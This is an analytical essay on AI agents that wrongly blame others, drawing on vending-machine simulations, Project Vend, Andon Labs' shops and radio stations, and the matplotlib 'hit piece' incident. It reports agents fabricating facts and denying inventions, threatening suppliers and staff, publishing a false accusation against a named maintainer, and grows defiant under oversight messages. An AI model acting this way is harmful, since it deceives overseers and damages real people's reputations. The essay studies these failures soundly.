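AI companies train their models to behave as a helpful assistant, and long conversations can weaken that behaviour. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) recorded the internal activity of three open models as they played 275 roles, and found a measure that separates the usual assistant from other characters. They then tracked this measure through conversations with simulated users, 100 in each of four areas and up to 15 turns long. The models drifted far from the assistant in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical ones about AI, but only slightly when they helped with writing or with coding, which is more like running a vending machine.

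Lu and colleagues also found that a model's position depended mainly on the user's latest message, which accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation, and much less on its previous position. This counts against the idea that a model keeps ranting just because it has already started. But Haiku had no user in the ordinary sense. It received tool results and a supplier's emails, and much of the other text in its context was its own. Its run was also far longer than 15 turns. Models can also drift without a human present. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) cites an earlier finding that LLaMA-2-70B drifted significantly within eight rounds of talking to itself.

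Haiku's run does resemble Lu and colleagues' results in one detail. When they artificially pushed models far away from the assistant, the models often became mystical and theatrical, which also fairly describes a legal threat that goes "beyond infinity". However, Backlund and Petersson had only Haiku's text, so there is no measurement of its internal activity to compare.

### Or was it just writing demand letters?

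In a demand letter, the sender states what they are owed, sets a deadline and threatens court action. Such letters often come in a series that ends with a final notice, and many appear in models' training data. Perhaps the agent kept writing the next letter in the series without ever reaching a lasting judgement about Everett.

This would explain the itemised claim and the deadlines. Thirty days is a normal first deadline. A person writing these letters would eventually sue or give up, but the agent had no way to sue and didn't give up. After sending a "final" notice, it could only send another that sounded more final, and shortening the deadline is an easy way to do that.

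Models express a lot of anger in this kind of role. Kwon, Shrestha and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Behavioral Alignment in Conflict Dialogue*, had pairs of models act out a refund dispute over a sports jersey bought for a sick nephew. They ran 250 dialogues for each of four models and compared them with 248 dialogues between people. Software that scores anger in text gave the people an average of 0.286. All the models scored higher, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored highest, at more than twice the human level. Yet Claude almost never walked away from the negotiation, and its anger didn't stop it from settling, so the anger seems to have been at least partly a writing style.

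A role can still affect what a model does. In the *Deal Me Maybe* (2026) negotiations, buyers whose instructions made them angry rejected the deal 87% of the time, compared with 57% for neutral buyers. So even if Haiku's emails began as a performance, the performance could have changed its later decisions.

A few experiments could help to separate belief from genre:

- **Show the agent its storage list partway through the series.** If it was writing because it believed that Everett had cheated, the threats should stop. If it was only continuing a series of letters, the next one might arrive anyway.
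- **Replace its old emails with a plain note of the same facts.** The note would say that it had paid for the order and seen nothing in storage for 77 days. If the next email is calm, the fury came from the earlier emails rather than from the belief.
- **Replace the letter with a form.** The agent would have to choose a reason for its claim, such as delay, loss in transit or fraud. If it chooses fraud, it has made the accusation without any help from the style of a demand letter.

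Evidence of anger inside the model would be harder to interpret. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) found that simple statistics about which words occur together can reproduce much of the evidence that models represent emotions. An anger detector might therefore be responding to the vocabulary of a demand letter.

The trace we have points to a mixture of causes. A belief that the stock had never arrived explains why the agent left it in storage while its money ran out, which the conventions of demand letters don't explain. The agent's habit of copying its own phrases and making them more extreme seems to better explain the one-second deadline to pay, since real demand letters don't set such deadlines.

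### The agent that noticed a date

Gemini 2.0 Flash, the model that recovered after rereading an old delivery email, had given up at message 245. More than 700 messages later, it was begging for something to do and offered to write a screenplay about a sentient vending machine. It then began telling its own story in the third person, as a listless agent with nothing to lose who reluctantly checks its inbox. The character did not notice the date that led Gemini to try restocking again until message 1,081.

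By the time the agent recovered, its context must have been full of despairing text it had written, so a long stretch of such text doesn't make recovery impossible. Agents often correct themselves in other settings too. *When to Intervene?* (2026) looked at pairs of errors within the same run and found that agents recovered from 57% of the later errors without help.

It may have helped that Gemini had blamed nobody, so when the date on the email contradicted its conclusion that the business was finished, it had no accusation to withdraw. It may also have helped that Gemini was writing a story, since a character can open an old email and discover something. A demand letter starts from the premise that the goods never came. Or the difference may just be chance, since this compares a single run of each model.

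## Silence and corrections in real AI-run shops

A language model wrote Adrian Everett's replies, so no person received Haiku's threats. Starting in early 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs let models run small shops for real customers. The people these agents dealt with were sometimes slow to answer and sometimes told them they were wrong.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes the first shop, a small refrigerator in the company's San Francisco office with baskets on top and an iPad for payment. Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran it for about a month under the name Claudius. Its instructions told it to make a profit and warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. They also introduced "the kind humans at Andon Labs", who would restock the fridge for an hourly fee. The customers were Anthropic employees, who requested products and reported problems on Slack.

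The agent also believed it was emailing wholesalers, but its email tool couldn't send real email, and Andon Labs played the wholesaler without telling it. If the agent had suspected Andon Labs of hiding something, it would have been right, and Anthropic concedes that parts of the set-up were "somewhat deceptive".

### The conversation with Sarah

On the afternoon of 31 March 2025, Claudius invented a conversation about restocking with someone called Sarah at Andon Labs. When an employee pointed out that no Sarah worked there, the agent became "quite irked", in Anthropic's words, and threatened to find "alternative options for restocking services".

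Overnight, the agent claimed to have signed its contract with Andon Labs in person at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the family's home in the cartoon *The Simpsons*. The next morning it promised to deliver products to customers itself, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Employees objected that a language model can't wear clothes or carry anything. The agent then tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security team.

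The episode ended after the agent noticed that the date was 1 April. Its notes described a meeting with security, also invented, where it was told that someone had modified it to believe it was a person as an April Fool's joke. It gave this explanation to some baffled employees and went back to running the shop. Nobody had planned a joke, and Anthropic does not know what triggered the episode or how the agent recovered.

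Without the full messages, the threat to Andon Labs can only be called a possible hostile attribution. Anthropic leans towards that reading. It remarks on how quickly the agent became suspicious, and compares this with other findings that its models can be righteous and over-eager in ways that might endanger legitimate businesses. The employee had also just given the agent an innocent explanation, which was true. But the excerpts Anthropic published contain no claim that anyone lied or meant harm, and a customer who only thought a contractor was disorganised might also threaten to go elsewhere.

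The false April Fool's story is a clearer claim about intent, since in it somebody tampered with the agent on purpose, though with a friendly motive. Gemini 2.0 Flash had also recovered with the help of a date, but it learned something true about its delivery from that date. Claudius used a real date to support a second invention, and Anthropic's account doesn't mention it ever accepting that Sarah did not exist.

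### Most corrections went better

By August 2025, Andon Labs had seven vending machines in the offices of AI companies and similar firms. Six different models ran the machines, which had more than 500 users. Andon Labs' *Safety Report* (2025) notes that the agents sometimes gave customers false information, for example about the status of an order. When somebody challenged an agent, it usually apologised and corrected itself.

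An agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5 was corrected much more harshly than Claudius. It told Axel, an Andon Labs employee, that it used a script to fill Amazon shopping carts, but it had no such script. When Axel asked whether it was lying, it denied this and gave him a name for the tool and a list of its inputs. He then accused it of trying to deceive people and said that Andon Labs might replace its model or shut it down permanently.

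The agent thanked him for flagging the problem and offered to send plain product links from then on. It never admitted that the tool was imaginary, but it made no threats and didn't question his motives. So an agent can keep defending something it made up without becoming hostile to the person who exposes it. One conversation with each model is too little evidence to conclude that GPT-5 is the less suspicious one.

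### Half an hour without a reply

One of the deployments had three agents, two to run the shop and a "CEO" to supervise them. Customers asked for refunds, which Andon Labs' staff had to make by hand, and the staff did not respond for a while. The CEO agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4, wrote in its reasoning text that the refund task was "blocked" and that more than thirty minutes had passed with no response. It called the silence "permanent". It then declared the payment system annihilated, customer operations destroyed and the foundation of its "empire" eliminated, with skull and explosion symbols between the phrases.

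The entry has a time on it, 7:09 in the evening. If that was local time, the staff may simply have gone home.

The agent doesn't attribute the blocking or annihilating to anyone. It correctly recorded that staff had not replied, but it gave no reason, such as that they were ignoring it or sabotaging the business. By the three-part test, this is alarm without blame. Andon Labs says the excerpt is one of many similar traces from the same crisis, so an unpublished one might contain an accusation.

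The agent's worst factual error was treating a delay as permanent. Sonnet had made a similar error in the simulation when it mistook an empty storage room for a broken system. An agent that believes help will never come has little reason to wait and may sound desperate.

An agent's alarm can do damage even when the agent blames nobody. The CEO agent filled its records with practically meaningless notes and tasks, and Andon Labs found that in extreme cases agents stopped using their tools efficiently. Andon Labs also worried that alarmed language could cause a catastrophic misunderstanding. A bank might reasonably take an email about a "nuclear payment apocalypse" for a threat.

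### Louder between agents

Many of the models that Andon Labs tested tended to use exaggerated language. The tendency seemed to grow over time, as models read their own and each other's messages and exaggerated a little more with each exchange. It was often strongest in messages between agents, which were consistently wordier and less professional than messages to customers.

The agents used equally extravagant language when things went well. After a customer suggested stocking gym passes, an operations agent told the CEO agent that it was "EXECUTING IMMEDIATELY!" and promised a proposal within two hours. The CEO replied that $500 a month in sales would mean "EMPIRE TRANSFORMATION!" An agent that exaggerates good news this much will probably exaggerate a slow refund too, so extreme wording is poor evidence of hostility.

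Anthropic saw something similar in the second phase of its own shop. Claude Sonnet 4, and later Sonnet 4.5, replaced Sonnet 3.7, and Claudius had a CEO agent named Seymour Cash. According to *Project Vend: Phase two* (2025), staff sometimes arrived in the morning to find that the two agents had chatted all night about "eternal transcendence". In one exchange, they celebrated 12 hours and 47 minutes of work that had taken the business from nothing to $527.

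Andon Labs and Anthropic may well be describing the same pair of agents. Both describe a shop called Vendings and Stuff with a CEO agent that talked of empires, so their observations are probably not independent.

One possible reason agents are worse with each other is that they match each other's style. A customer who receives a message in capital letters about an empire will usually answer normally or make a joke. Another copy of the same model is more likely to answer in the same style, which adds a second agent to the loop that may have driven Haiku's emails. This explanation is untested, because Andon Labs published no counts of such language and did not compare pairs of the same model with mixed pairs. Anthropic eventually stopped most of the late-night rambling with firmer instructions, which suggests that the habit was not deeply ingrained.

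### A report of shoplifting

In the second phase, an employee told Claudius that several people had been taking things from the fridge without paying. Unlike the $2 fee, this was a reason to suspect someone, because taking goods without paying is usually deliberate. A few of these people may still have meant to pay later or had trouble with the checkout.

The agent responded poorly to reports of theft. It planned to bill the culprits by message once it had a list of what was missing, but it didn't know who they were and had no way to find out. Then it asked the employee who had reported the thefts to become its security officer and offered $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. When another employee pointed out that it had no authority to hire anyone, it backed down and said the CEO would have to approve the job anyway.

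The agent never named a suspect, so it made no false accusation. Its more basic mistake came earlier, when it acted on one person's word. It had an inventory system and could pay Andon Labs to count the stock. Comparing the count with recorded sales would have shown how much, if anything, was missing.

Claudius was just as quick to believe claims that had nothing to do with theft, so its reaction to the shoplifting report looks more like credulity than suspicion. During a vote on a name for the CEO agent, one employee said that his whole part of the company had voted for "Big Dawg", and Claudius accepted this without evidence. When it was then suggested that the name be changed to "Big Mihir", Claudius announced that an employee called Mihir had been elected as the actual CEO.

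### Credit for a customer called Ben

The agents far more often trusted people who were taking advantage of them. Andon Labs calls all its agents "very sycophantic", meaning that they try very hard to please users, even when this hurts the business.

One agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4, held a Happy Hour during which everything cost $1, including special orders. When a customer asked whether that covered a Tesla Cybertruck, the agent said yes and added the truck to the bill, which came to $14.

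During the same promotion, the agent offered customers $50 of store credit for $1. A customer the report calls Ben asked for a thousand of these, or $50,000 of credit for $1,000. The agent first got the sum wrong and offered him $1,000 of credit for his $1,000. When Ben corrected it, the agent agreed, then let him pay the $1,000 out of the credit he was buying. After another $13 of Happy Hour orders, he had $48,987 of credit left.

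The agent gave Ben 10 out of 10 for trust, a score that a customer had asked it to include in its messages. When somebody finally asked whether the Happy Hour was affordable, it worked out that it had promised goods costing about $493,345 in return for $40. Yet its alert to Andon Labs described Ben's $1,000 as a "major cash injection" that stood between the business and bankruptcy. This is a clear case of over-trust, because the agent had most of the facts it needed to see that Ben was exploiting it but portrayed him as its rescuer. The plain question about money was enough to make it cancel orders, but it didn't change the agent's opinion of Ben.

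Other agents made smaller mistakes of the same kind:

- In the first phase, Claudius handed out discount codes to people who pestered it on Slack, and gave away a tungsten cube. An employee pointed out that nearly all its customers qualified for its 25% staff discount. It announced a plan to end discounts and was offering them again within days.
- Somebody created a Slack profile identical to an Andon Labs employee's and persuaded an agent to resell MacBooks for $5 each. A person still had to approve purchases, so no order went through. The agent could see only names, which made the impostor hard to detect.
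- Anthropic hoped that Seymour Cash would be stricter than Claudius. Discounts fell by about 80%, but the CEO agent approved lenient treatment for customers about eight times as often as it refused, and it tripled the number of refunds.

The business still did better in the second phase than in the first, though Claudius remained easy to fool. Anthropic found that weeks with a loss largely disappeared, partly because of a rule that made Claudius look up prices and delivery times before quoting them.

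In the simulated vending business, two agents accused somebody of cheating them, although the suppliers were honest. In the offices, customers tried to trick the agents, often several times a day at each machine, and the agents mostly believed them. The agents would have done better to trust the suppliers and doubt the customers. Claudius made both mistakes in the same month, when it gave metal cubes to hagglers and threatened the people who filled its fridge, so a general tendency towards suspicion can't explain its behaviour.

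Anthropic suspects that training its models to be helpful made these agents behave like a friend who wants to be nice. An agent may extend that goodwill to customers but not to suppliers or billers, because customers on Slack look more like the users a model learns to help. However, Andon Labs' staff also wrote to the agents on Slack, and Claudius threatened them anyway. A test could give the same agent the same broken promise, once from a customer and once from a supplier.

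### The shop, the café and the radio stations of 2026

In 2026 Andon Labs gave Luna, an agent running on a Claude model, $100,000 and a lease on a shop in San Francisco. Luna hired people to work there, and one of them came in late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written a policy of giving a formal warning after three unexcused late arrivals in 30 days, but it lost track of the policy and routinely forgave the lateness, according to The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026). It recommended dismissal only after Andon Labs told it to search its memory for the rules and consider whether the employee was a good fit.

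Reports differ on how lenient Luna was. The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* (2026) mentions months of warnings and extra training. LobsterBlog's *The Leniency Was the Leash* (2026), a second-hand summary of Andon Labs' findings, reports that Luna and the café's agent forgave 27 late arrivals without a warning. In both accounts, the agent was slow to judge someone harshly despite plenty of cause. Petersson said a human manager would have acted much sooner. He also expects agents to become harsher, because he thinks companies are increasingly training models to pursue goals ruthlessly.

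Luna's other reactions were mild too. When it saw on the security camera that an employee was looking at a phone, it updated the staff handbook, according to *Success* magazine. When strangers online dismissed the shop as a stunt, it wrote in Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business* that their scepticism was "fair".

The Stockholm café's agent, Mona, runs on Google's Gemini. Mona faced plenty of commercial friction, most of it caused by its own mistakes. It ordered bread too late for the day's sandwiches and bought 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of staff. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that an Andon Labs employee blamed Mona's limited context window. Mona also booked a delivery for 5 a.m. on a Sunday, when the driver had no key or door code, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Meet Mona, the AI Who Runs a Stockholm Coffee Shop* (2026).

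After a mistaken order, Mona often sent the supplier several emails headed "EMERGENCY". These emails again showed alarm, and they were a nuisance for the supplier, but they didn't blame it for anything. None of these accounts of the shop or the café describes an agent accusing a supplier, customer or employee of bad faith. Reporters and Andon Labs chose which incidents to describe, but they would probably have included something as newsworthy as an AI manager accusing its baker of fraud.

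The radio stations produced a comparable case. Andon Labs gave each of four models $20 and a station, and told them to develop a radio personality and turn a profit. When the Gemini presenter could no longer afford songs, it told listeners that it faced "an absolute digital blockade" and that "corporate algorithms" had shut off its supplies (O'Brien, *AI radio hosts demonstrate why AI can't be trusted alone*). The innocent explanation was its own low bank balance, and it controlled the station's finances. Its claim resembles the FBI report, which also blamed a faceless culprit. But a presenter told to develop a personality might rant about censorship as part of the act, much as Haiku might have been writing the next demand letter in a series.

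The Claude Haiku 4.5 agent running one radio station became interested in trade unions and tried to quit. The Decoder's *Four AI models ran radio stations for six months* reports that Andon Labs set up automatic messages to encourage the agent, which treated them as orders from an authority and grew defiant. It told listeners that the system was "designed to keep me performing". This was fairer than the FBI-run agent's view of its own reminders as possible crimes, because the messages were meant to keep the station on the air. The station now runs on a newer Claude model and seems calmer. The GPT station had no such trouble over the same six months.

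A newer deployment may give better evidence about suppliers. Beam, an agent made by the AI company Reflection, is running a vending business in the company's New York office. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Andon Labs does not act as Beam's supplier, so Beam has to find stock and arrange deliveries itself. The evaluation is ongoing, and Andon Labs plans to turn selected moments from it into replayable environments, which would let researchers test several models on the same late delivery.

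## A refused code contribution treated as prejudice

In February 2026, an agent called MJ Rathbun offered a small speed improvement to matplotlib, a free library that programmers use to draw charts, and a volunteer turned it down under a stated rule. The agent took the refusal as a personal wrong. No money was involved, but an agent could just as easily react this way when a bank or a landlord turns down a request. Haiku threatened a simulated supplier, and Claudius threatened people who were helping to run the experiment, but Rathbun published its accusation on the open internet against a real person, using his full name.

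### From a closed request to a public post

The agent ran on OpenClaw, free software that people install on their own computers to run an agent with little supervision. On 10 February it sent matplotlib a pull request, a proposed code change that a maintainer can accept or close. Scott Shambaugh, one of matplotlib's volunteer maintainers, closed it.

In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, the first of four posts under that title, Shambaugh explains that matplotlib requires every new contribution to involve a human who understands the change. The project adopted this rule because coding agents were flooding its volunteers with poor work. Shambaugh had also set this task aside for beginners because he wanted a new programmer to learn on a real task where little could go wrong. He had found the improvement himself, and he spent longer writing it up than he would have spent making the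 change.

The agent's own log, published as Rathbun (2026), *Two Hours of War*, records what it did next. It searched GitHub, which hosts the code, for Shambaugh's past contributions, and labelled the search "Research the target". It found at least seven of his performance improvements that matplotlib had accepted. It then wrote and published a blog post called *Gatekeeping in Open Source: The Scott Shambaugh Story*, and linked to it under the closed request. The first link didn't work, so the agent deleted the comment and posted it again.

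In the post, which was about 1,100 words long, the agent claimed that Shambaugh had "lashed out" because he felt threatened by an AI, and that he was protecting "his little fiefdom". It made up his private thoughts: "If an AI can do this, what's my value?" According to Shambaugh, it also searched the internet for personal information about him and used this to argue that he was "better than this".

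The agent soon apologised in a post whose web address is dated 11 February, the same date as the log. In the text saved as Longterm Wiki's *Matplotlib Truce and Lessons Learned*, the agent called its response "personal and unfair" and wrote that it should have asked for clarification instead of escalating. It left the original post online.

### What the agent knew and what it made up

| The agent's claim | Its basis |
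|---|---|
| The task was for human contributors | Shambaugh's closing comment |
| The new code was 36% faster | A benchmark in matplotlib's description of the task |
| Shambaugh does the same kind of work | His public record on GitHub |
| He felt threatened and insecure | None |
| He was protecting his ego, not the project | None |

The agent's request, the opening of which survives in Longterm Wiki's *PR #31132*, correctly attributed the 36% figure to a benchmark Shambaugh had run. In its log, though, the agent accused him of hypocrisy by contrasting his accepted 25% improvement with "my 36% speedup". The 36% speedup saved about seven millionths of a second each time the code ran.

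In the vending simulation, the agents went wrong because they didn't check their storage or their bank balance. Rathbun did plenty of research but read hostility into what it found. Shambaugh's interest in performance could have explained why he had written up the task, but the agent took it as proof that he wanted such work for himself. In Crick and Dodge's six steps, this is mainly a failure of interpretation, although the agent may also have missed the policy, since it promised in its apology to read project policies before contributing.

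This was hostile attribution under the three-part test. The closing comment contained an innocent explanation, the agent quoted that comment in its log, and matplotlib's policy was public. The agent acted on its belief by publishing the post and linking to it.

The condition about blame is harder to apply here, because a refusal is always deliberate. The agent had a fair complaint that nobody had judged its code on technical merit, and people can reasonably disagree about whether a project should have such a rule. The agent could have objected to the rule on those grounds, but it claimed instead that the rule was an excuse for one man's insecurity and called his decision prejudice and discrimination.

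Nobody can check a motive directly, but the evidence is against Rathbun's claim. The policy already existed and covered any new code. The maintainer had measured the improvement, written instructions for it and left it for a stranger to make, which someone who feared competition would be unlikely to do. The maintainers later decided that the gain varied too much between machines to be worth having, so they wouldn't have accepted the code from a human either. The agent was very probably wrong, and because it published its claim, it also made a false accusation.

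### The personality file

About six days after the post, the person who ran the agent came forward anonymously and described the project as a social experiment to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. Shambaugh reproduces parts of their account and all of the agent's SOUL.md, a plain-English file that gives an OpenClaw agent its personality. OpenClaw adds this file to the system prompt, and the agent can edit it.

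Rathbun's file began by describing the agent as important and "a scientific programming God!" It included instructions to have strong opinions, "call things out", champion free speech and not stand down when right. Another line read "Don't let humans or AI bully or intimidate you". The "only real rule" was not to be an asshole and not to leak private information, with everything else "fair game".

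The line about bullying may matter most, because it affects how the agent interprets other people as well as how it answers them. An agent told to resist bullies may take a refusal as bullying. This agent also had a benchmark showing that its code was faster, so it could easily conclude that it was right and shouldn't stand down.

The operator had also told the agent to blog often about its work, so that they could read the blog instead of getting messages. When the agent reported a comment on its code, they usually replied "you respond, dont ask me". So the agent routinely published posts, and according to the operator, nobody read this one before it was published.

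OpenClaw's default file has more to discourage this than Rathbun's did. One version of the *SOUL.md template* includes advice to be careful with anything public and to ask before acting externally when in doubt. Another instead has an instruction to check before taking public actions that nobody requested. Rathbun's file had neither line, but the default may have been different in February, so it isn't clear that anyone removed a safeguard.

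OpenClaw's guide to writing these files lists "maintain professionalism at all times" as an example of a bad rule, though it also warns that the tone should suit public replies. When Rathbun reported that people disliked its post, the operator's only correction was "you should act more professional". The agent may have apologized because of that message, or it may have reconsidered without prompting from the operator.

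It's unclear who wrote the combative lines. The operator says they don't know when the lines about standing firm and free speech appeared, and that the agent had spent time on Moltbook, a social network for agents. The agent might have picked up the ideas there and added them itself. But Shambaugh thinks the free speech line, which misspells "amendment", sounds distinctly human. He is probably right, since language models rarely make spelling mistakes. The line about bullying has no similar clue to who wrote it.

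The file still seems a mild cause for such a strong effect. One writer Shambaugh quotes calls it "a very tame configuration", and it contains nothing about prejudice against AI. Shambaugh also knows of no other attacks by the agent, though it kept sending code to other projects. The file could still be the cause, because by then the operator had told the agent to be more professional. A proper test would give the same closing comment to many copies of the agent, with and without the file's combative lines.

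### A familiar kind of blog post

For years, many online arguments about gatekeeping have taken the form of callout posts. The writer names an offender, searches his record for hypocrisy, alleges a hidden motive and asks the community to choose a side. Rathbun's post did all of this, with stock phrases such as "Let that sink in". A commenter on Shambaugh's blog called it a generic callout adjusted to the situation.

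The agent may have made up a motive because it was writing a callout post. Such a post needs a motive, just as Haiku's demand letters needed a broken promise, and a model that has started writing one will tend to supply the motive whether or not it has evidence. The real reason, that the maintainer followed a rule the agent hadn't read, would not have suited a callout post.

But the form doesn't explain why the agent chose to write a callout post. People whose code is refused often ask why or read the rules, and models have presumably seen plenty of that too. The personality file explains this choice better. Perhaps it made the agent more likely to start a public fight, and the agent then wrote the way people usually do in one.

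The log is weak evidence that the accusation was more than rhetoric. Rathbun formatted it as a work report, with headings for technical details, obstacles and next steps, but still repeated the claim of "ego and insecurity" there. The evidence is weak because the agent wrote the log within hours of the post and published the log too. Having the agent choose a reason on a private form, as suggested for Haiku, would be a better test.

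### Did a person write it?

The Decoder reports that the operator has apologised to Shambaugh but denies ordering the attack or reading the post in advance. Shambaugh calls the apology half-hearted, but he mostly believes the denial. He estimates a 75% chance that the agent acted without direction, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a person wrote the post while pretending to be an agent.

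Shambaugh has good evidence that a person didn't write the post. The agent's accounts were active day and night for 59 hours, and he found that the post came eight hours in. The agent researched him and wrote two long posts faster than a person could have done by hand. The posts read like AI writing, while the operator's statement is rambling and has spelling mistakes. The statement also uses curly apostrophes, while the agent's posts use straight ones.

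This evidence does much less to rule out that a human told the agent to write the post. An agent that runs for 59 hours can still receive a message in the eighth hour, and "write a post about this guy" takes seconds to type. The main evidence that nobody sent such a message is the operator's own statement. The agent wrote in a later comment that its operator's guidance came only after the incident. But the operator could have prompted that comment, and in it the agent also seemed to claim that it had deployed itself.

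There are other reasons for doubt. The operator is anonymous, waited six days to come forward and kept the agent running all that time. Somebody also created a cryptocurrency named after Rathbun within a couple of hours of the story spreading, so the attention could be profitable, although Shambaugh suspects unrelated opportunists. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* calls Rathbun an "alleged AI agent" and notes that people had been posing as agents on Moltbook. However, an operator who wanted a stunt would probably have told the agent to attack more than one person, and wouldn't have wanted it to apologise so soon.

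Shambaugh argues that it makes little difference whether the operator or the agent started the attack, because easy, untraceable harassment is dangerous either way. That's true of the danger, but if the operator asked for the attack, the hostile reading may also have been the operator's. The case would then show only that the agent was willing to write it up.

The agent's trace could have settled this, but it is probably gone. Slashdot's *Hit Piece-Writing AI Deleted. But Is This a Warning About AI-Generated Harassment?* (2026) reports that the operator deleted the virtual machine and server that the agent ran on. The operator also switched between models from several companies, so outsiders don't know which one wrote the post.

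### Retaliation or pressure?

Shambaugh describes the post as an attempt to shame him into accepting the code, or, in security jargon, an "autonomous influence operation against a supply chain gatekeeper". He also compares it with tests in which Anthropic's models used blackmail to avoid being shut down. On this view, the accusation of prejudice was more a pressure tactic than a sincere grievance.

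The log mostly suggests that Rathbun was retaliating rather than trying to get its code accepted. Under the heading "Counterattack", Rathbun listed its aims as calling out gatekeeping and creating a permanent public record. Its lessons included "Fight back". It planned to watch whether Shambaugh "doubles down", which does suggest pressure, but it didn't mention getting the request reopened. It listed an appeal to the other maintainers only as something to consider later, though an agent mainly trying to get its code accepted would have started there.

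Shambaugh predicts that such an attack would already work against the right person. He was unusually well prepared, since he knew at once that the writer was an agent and had time to publish his own account that day. Even so, about a quarter of the online comments he saw sided with the agent, mostly where people had linked directly to its blog. Those readers saw the accusation but not the rule that explained the refusal. A shop or a landlord could face the same problem with a false review.

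### The insurance dispute and other reports

The exchange between the agent and Shambaugh in the matplotlib case is well documented because their messages were public, but the operator's role and what caused the incident are poorly documented.

A dispute with an insurer is much closer to commerce, but there is very little evidence for it. In a single sentence of *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents*, an article for actuaries, Li describes how an OpenClaw agent escalated a dispute with an insurance company and the company reopened an investigation. Li doesn't name the insurer, and the source is a blog run by a payments company.

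Even if this happened as described, it may not be hostile attribution. A customer can challenge an insurer's decision without thinking that anyone acted in bad faith, and sometimes the decision is wrong. To apply the three-part test, we'd need the agent's emails, the policy and the user's request. Li adds that it wasn't easy to reconstruct what the agent did or why.

Rathbun's post didn't get its code accepted, but this agent's escalation apparently got the case reviewed again. If companies often give way when an agent complains forcefully, operators will have a reason to keep their agents combative, and an agent that keeps notes on what worked might learn to complain that way again.

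A complaint to a regulator, a one-star review or a mistaken chargeback, in which a customer's bank takes a payment back from the seller, would be a better test of how agents treat ordinary friction. But these rarely become public in a form that shows an agent was responsible. The bank and the seller see a chargeback under the customer's name, without the agent's reasoning. Rathbun's mistake became known because it happened on GitHub, where anyone could read the refusal and the reply.

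## Simulations in which some suppliers do cheat

The suppliers in the first vending simulation were honest, but in November 2025 Andon Labs released a second version in which some are not, and an agent can lose its money by trusting them. Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* keeps the same basic job and adds several kinds of trouble:

- Some suppliers quote unreasonable prices or try a bait-and-switch, offering one deal and then substituting a worse one.
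- Deliveries can run late.
- A supplier that the agent has come to rely on can go out of business.
- Unhappy customers can write at any time to demand expensive refunds.

Honest suppliers also haggle for as much as they can get, so a high quote alone isn't evidence of cheating. A parcel that fails to arrive could now be due to a slow courier, a bankruptcy or fraud. The buyer sees the same result in each case, as with the ruined puzzle in Dodge's experiment.

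A run covers a simulated year and takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages. The agent has better tools for notes and reminders than before, and its system prompt states that only its year-end bank balance will count.

In a companion test, Vending-Bench Arena, several agents run competing vending machines at the same location. They can email each other, trade and send money, but each gets its own score. According to the Japanese site TechFeed, the agents know that their rivals are AIs, but human pseudonyms hide which model each rival is.

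### Paying a supplier too soon

OpenAI's GPT-5.1 did poorly in early results, mostly because it had what Andon Labs called "too much trust in its environment and its suppliers" (quoted in Futurism). In one case it paid a supplier before receiving an order specification.

Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that a much later model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, wired roughly thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as its predecessor, Opus 4.7, did. In one run it spent over $9,000, eighteen times its starting money, on a "membership". It also negotiated poorly with suppliers in general, accepting prices about twice as high as Opus 4.7 did.

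Memory may be part of the reason. Opus 4.8 did much better when Andon Labs lowered its reasoning effort from "Max" to "High". At "Max" it wrote about five times as much reasoning, and the software had to condense its history into a summary more than twice as often. Andon Labs suspects that the agent forgot more as a result, and offers this as an explanation for the low scores in general. It could also explain some of the payments to fraudsters, since an agent that has forgotten a bad experience with a supplier may pay that supplier again. But Opus 4.8 still did worse than Opus 4.7 at the lower setting, so forgetting can't be the only cause.

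### How suspicious is a missing parcel?

An agent in this simulation can't assume good faith, so it needs to estimate how strongly a late delivery suggests cheating. The numbers in this example are made up.

Suppose that 2% of suppliers are frauds who take the money and send nothing. Honest suppliers miss the promised morning 20% of the time. Two days later, 2% of all their orders are still missing, and after a week only 0.1% are. Out of 1,000 orders, 20 go to frauds and 980 to honest suppliers.

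| How long the agent has waited | Missing orders from frauds | Missing orders from honest suppliers | Chance that a missing order is a fraud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promised morning | 20 | 196 | 9% |
| Two days more | 20 | about 20 | 50% |
| A week | 20 | about 1 | 95% |

Each percentage is the number of missing orders from frauds divided by all missing orders. On the first morning, that is 20 out of 216. The frauds' orders stay missing, and the chance that a missing order is from a fraud rises only because the honest orders keep arriving.

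The base rate matters just as much. The suppliers in Backlund and Petersson's original simulation were honest, so even a month's delay would have been poor evidence of theft. If 30% of suppliers were frauds, the chance of theft would already be 68% on the first morning of a delay.

All this assumes that the parcel really is missing. Haiku's parcel from Adrian Everett was in storage. Fraudulent suppliers in this example never ship anything, so checking storage would have cut the chance of fraud to zero.

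### When is an accusation worth making?

Accusing an honest supplier has a cost, and so does letting a fraud off. Call these costs C_false and C_miss, and call the chance of fraud *p*. An agent that accuses the supplier will be wrong with probability 1 − *p*, so on average it loses (1 − *p*) × C_false. An agent that keeps quiet loses *p* × C_miss on average. Accusing is the cheaper choice only when

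(1 − *p*) × C_false < *p* × C_miss,

which rearranges to

*p* > C_false / (C_false + C_miss).

Suppose a false accusation costs $200, because the supplier stops offering good prices, and accusing a real fraud recovers $50. The agent should then accuse only if the probability of fraud is above 200/250, or 0.8. On the first morning, an accusation would cost $181 on average and silence about $5. After two days, an accusation would cost $99 and silence $25, so the agent should still keep quiet even though the chance of fraud is about even. Accusing becomes cheaper only after a week, when it would cost $9 and silence $48.

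The comparison leaves out the option of waiting. On the second day, the agent faces an average loss of $25 if it decides to let the matter drop. If it instead waits until the end of the week and accuses the supplier only if the goods still haven't come, the average loss falls to about $5, because nearly all the honest orders will have arrived by then. Waiting therefore saves about $20 per missing order, minus the cost of the delay, provided the agent can still get its money back after a week.

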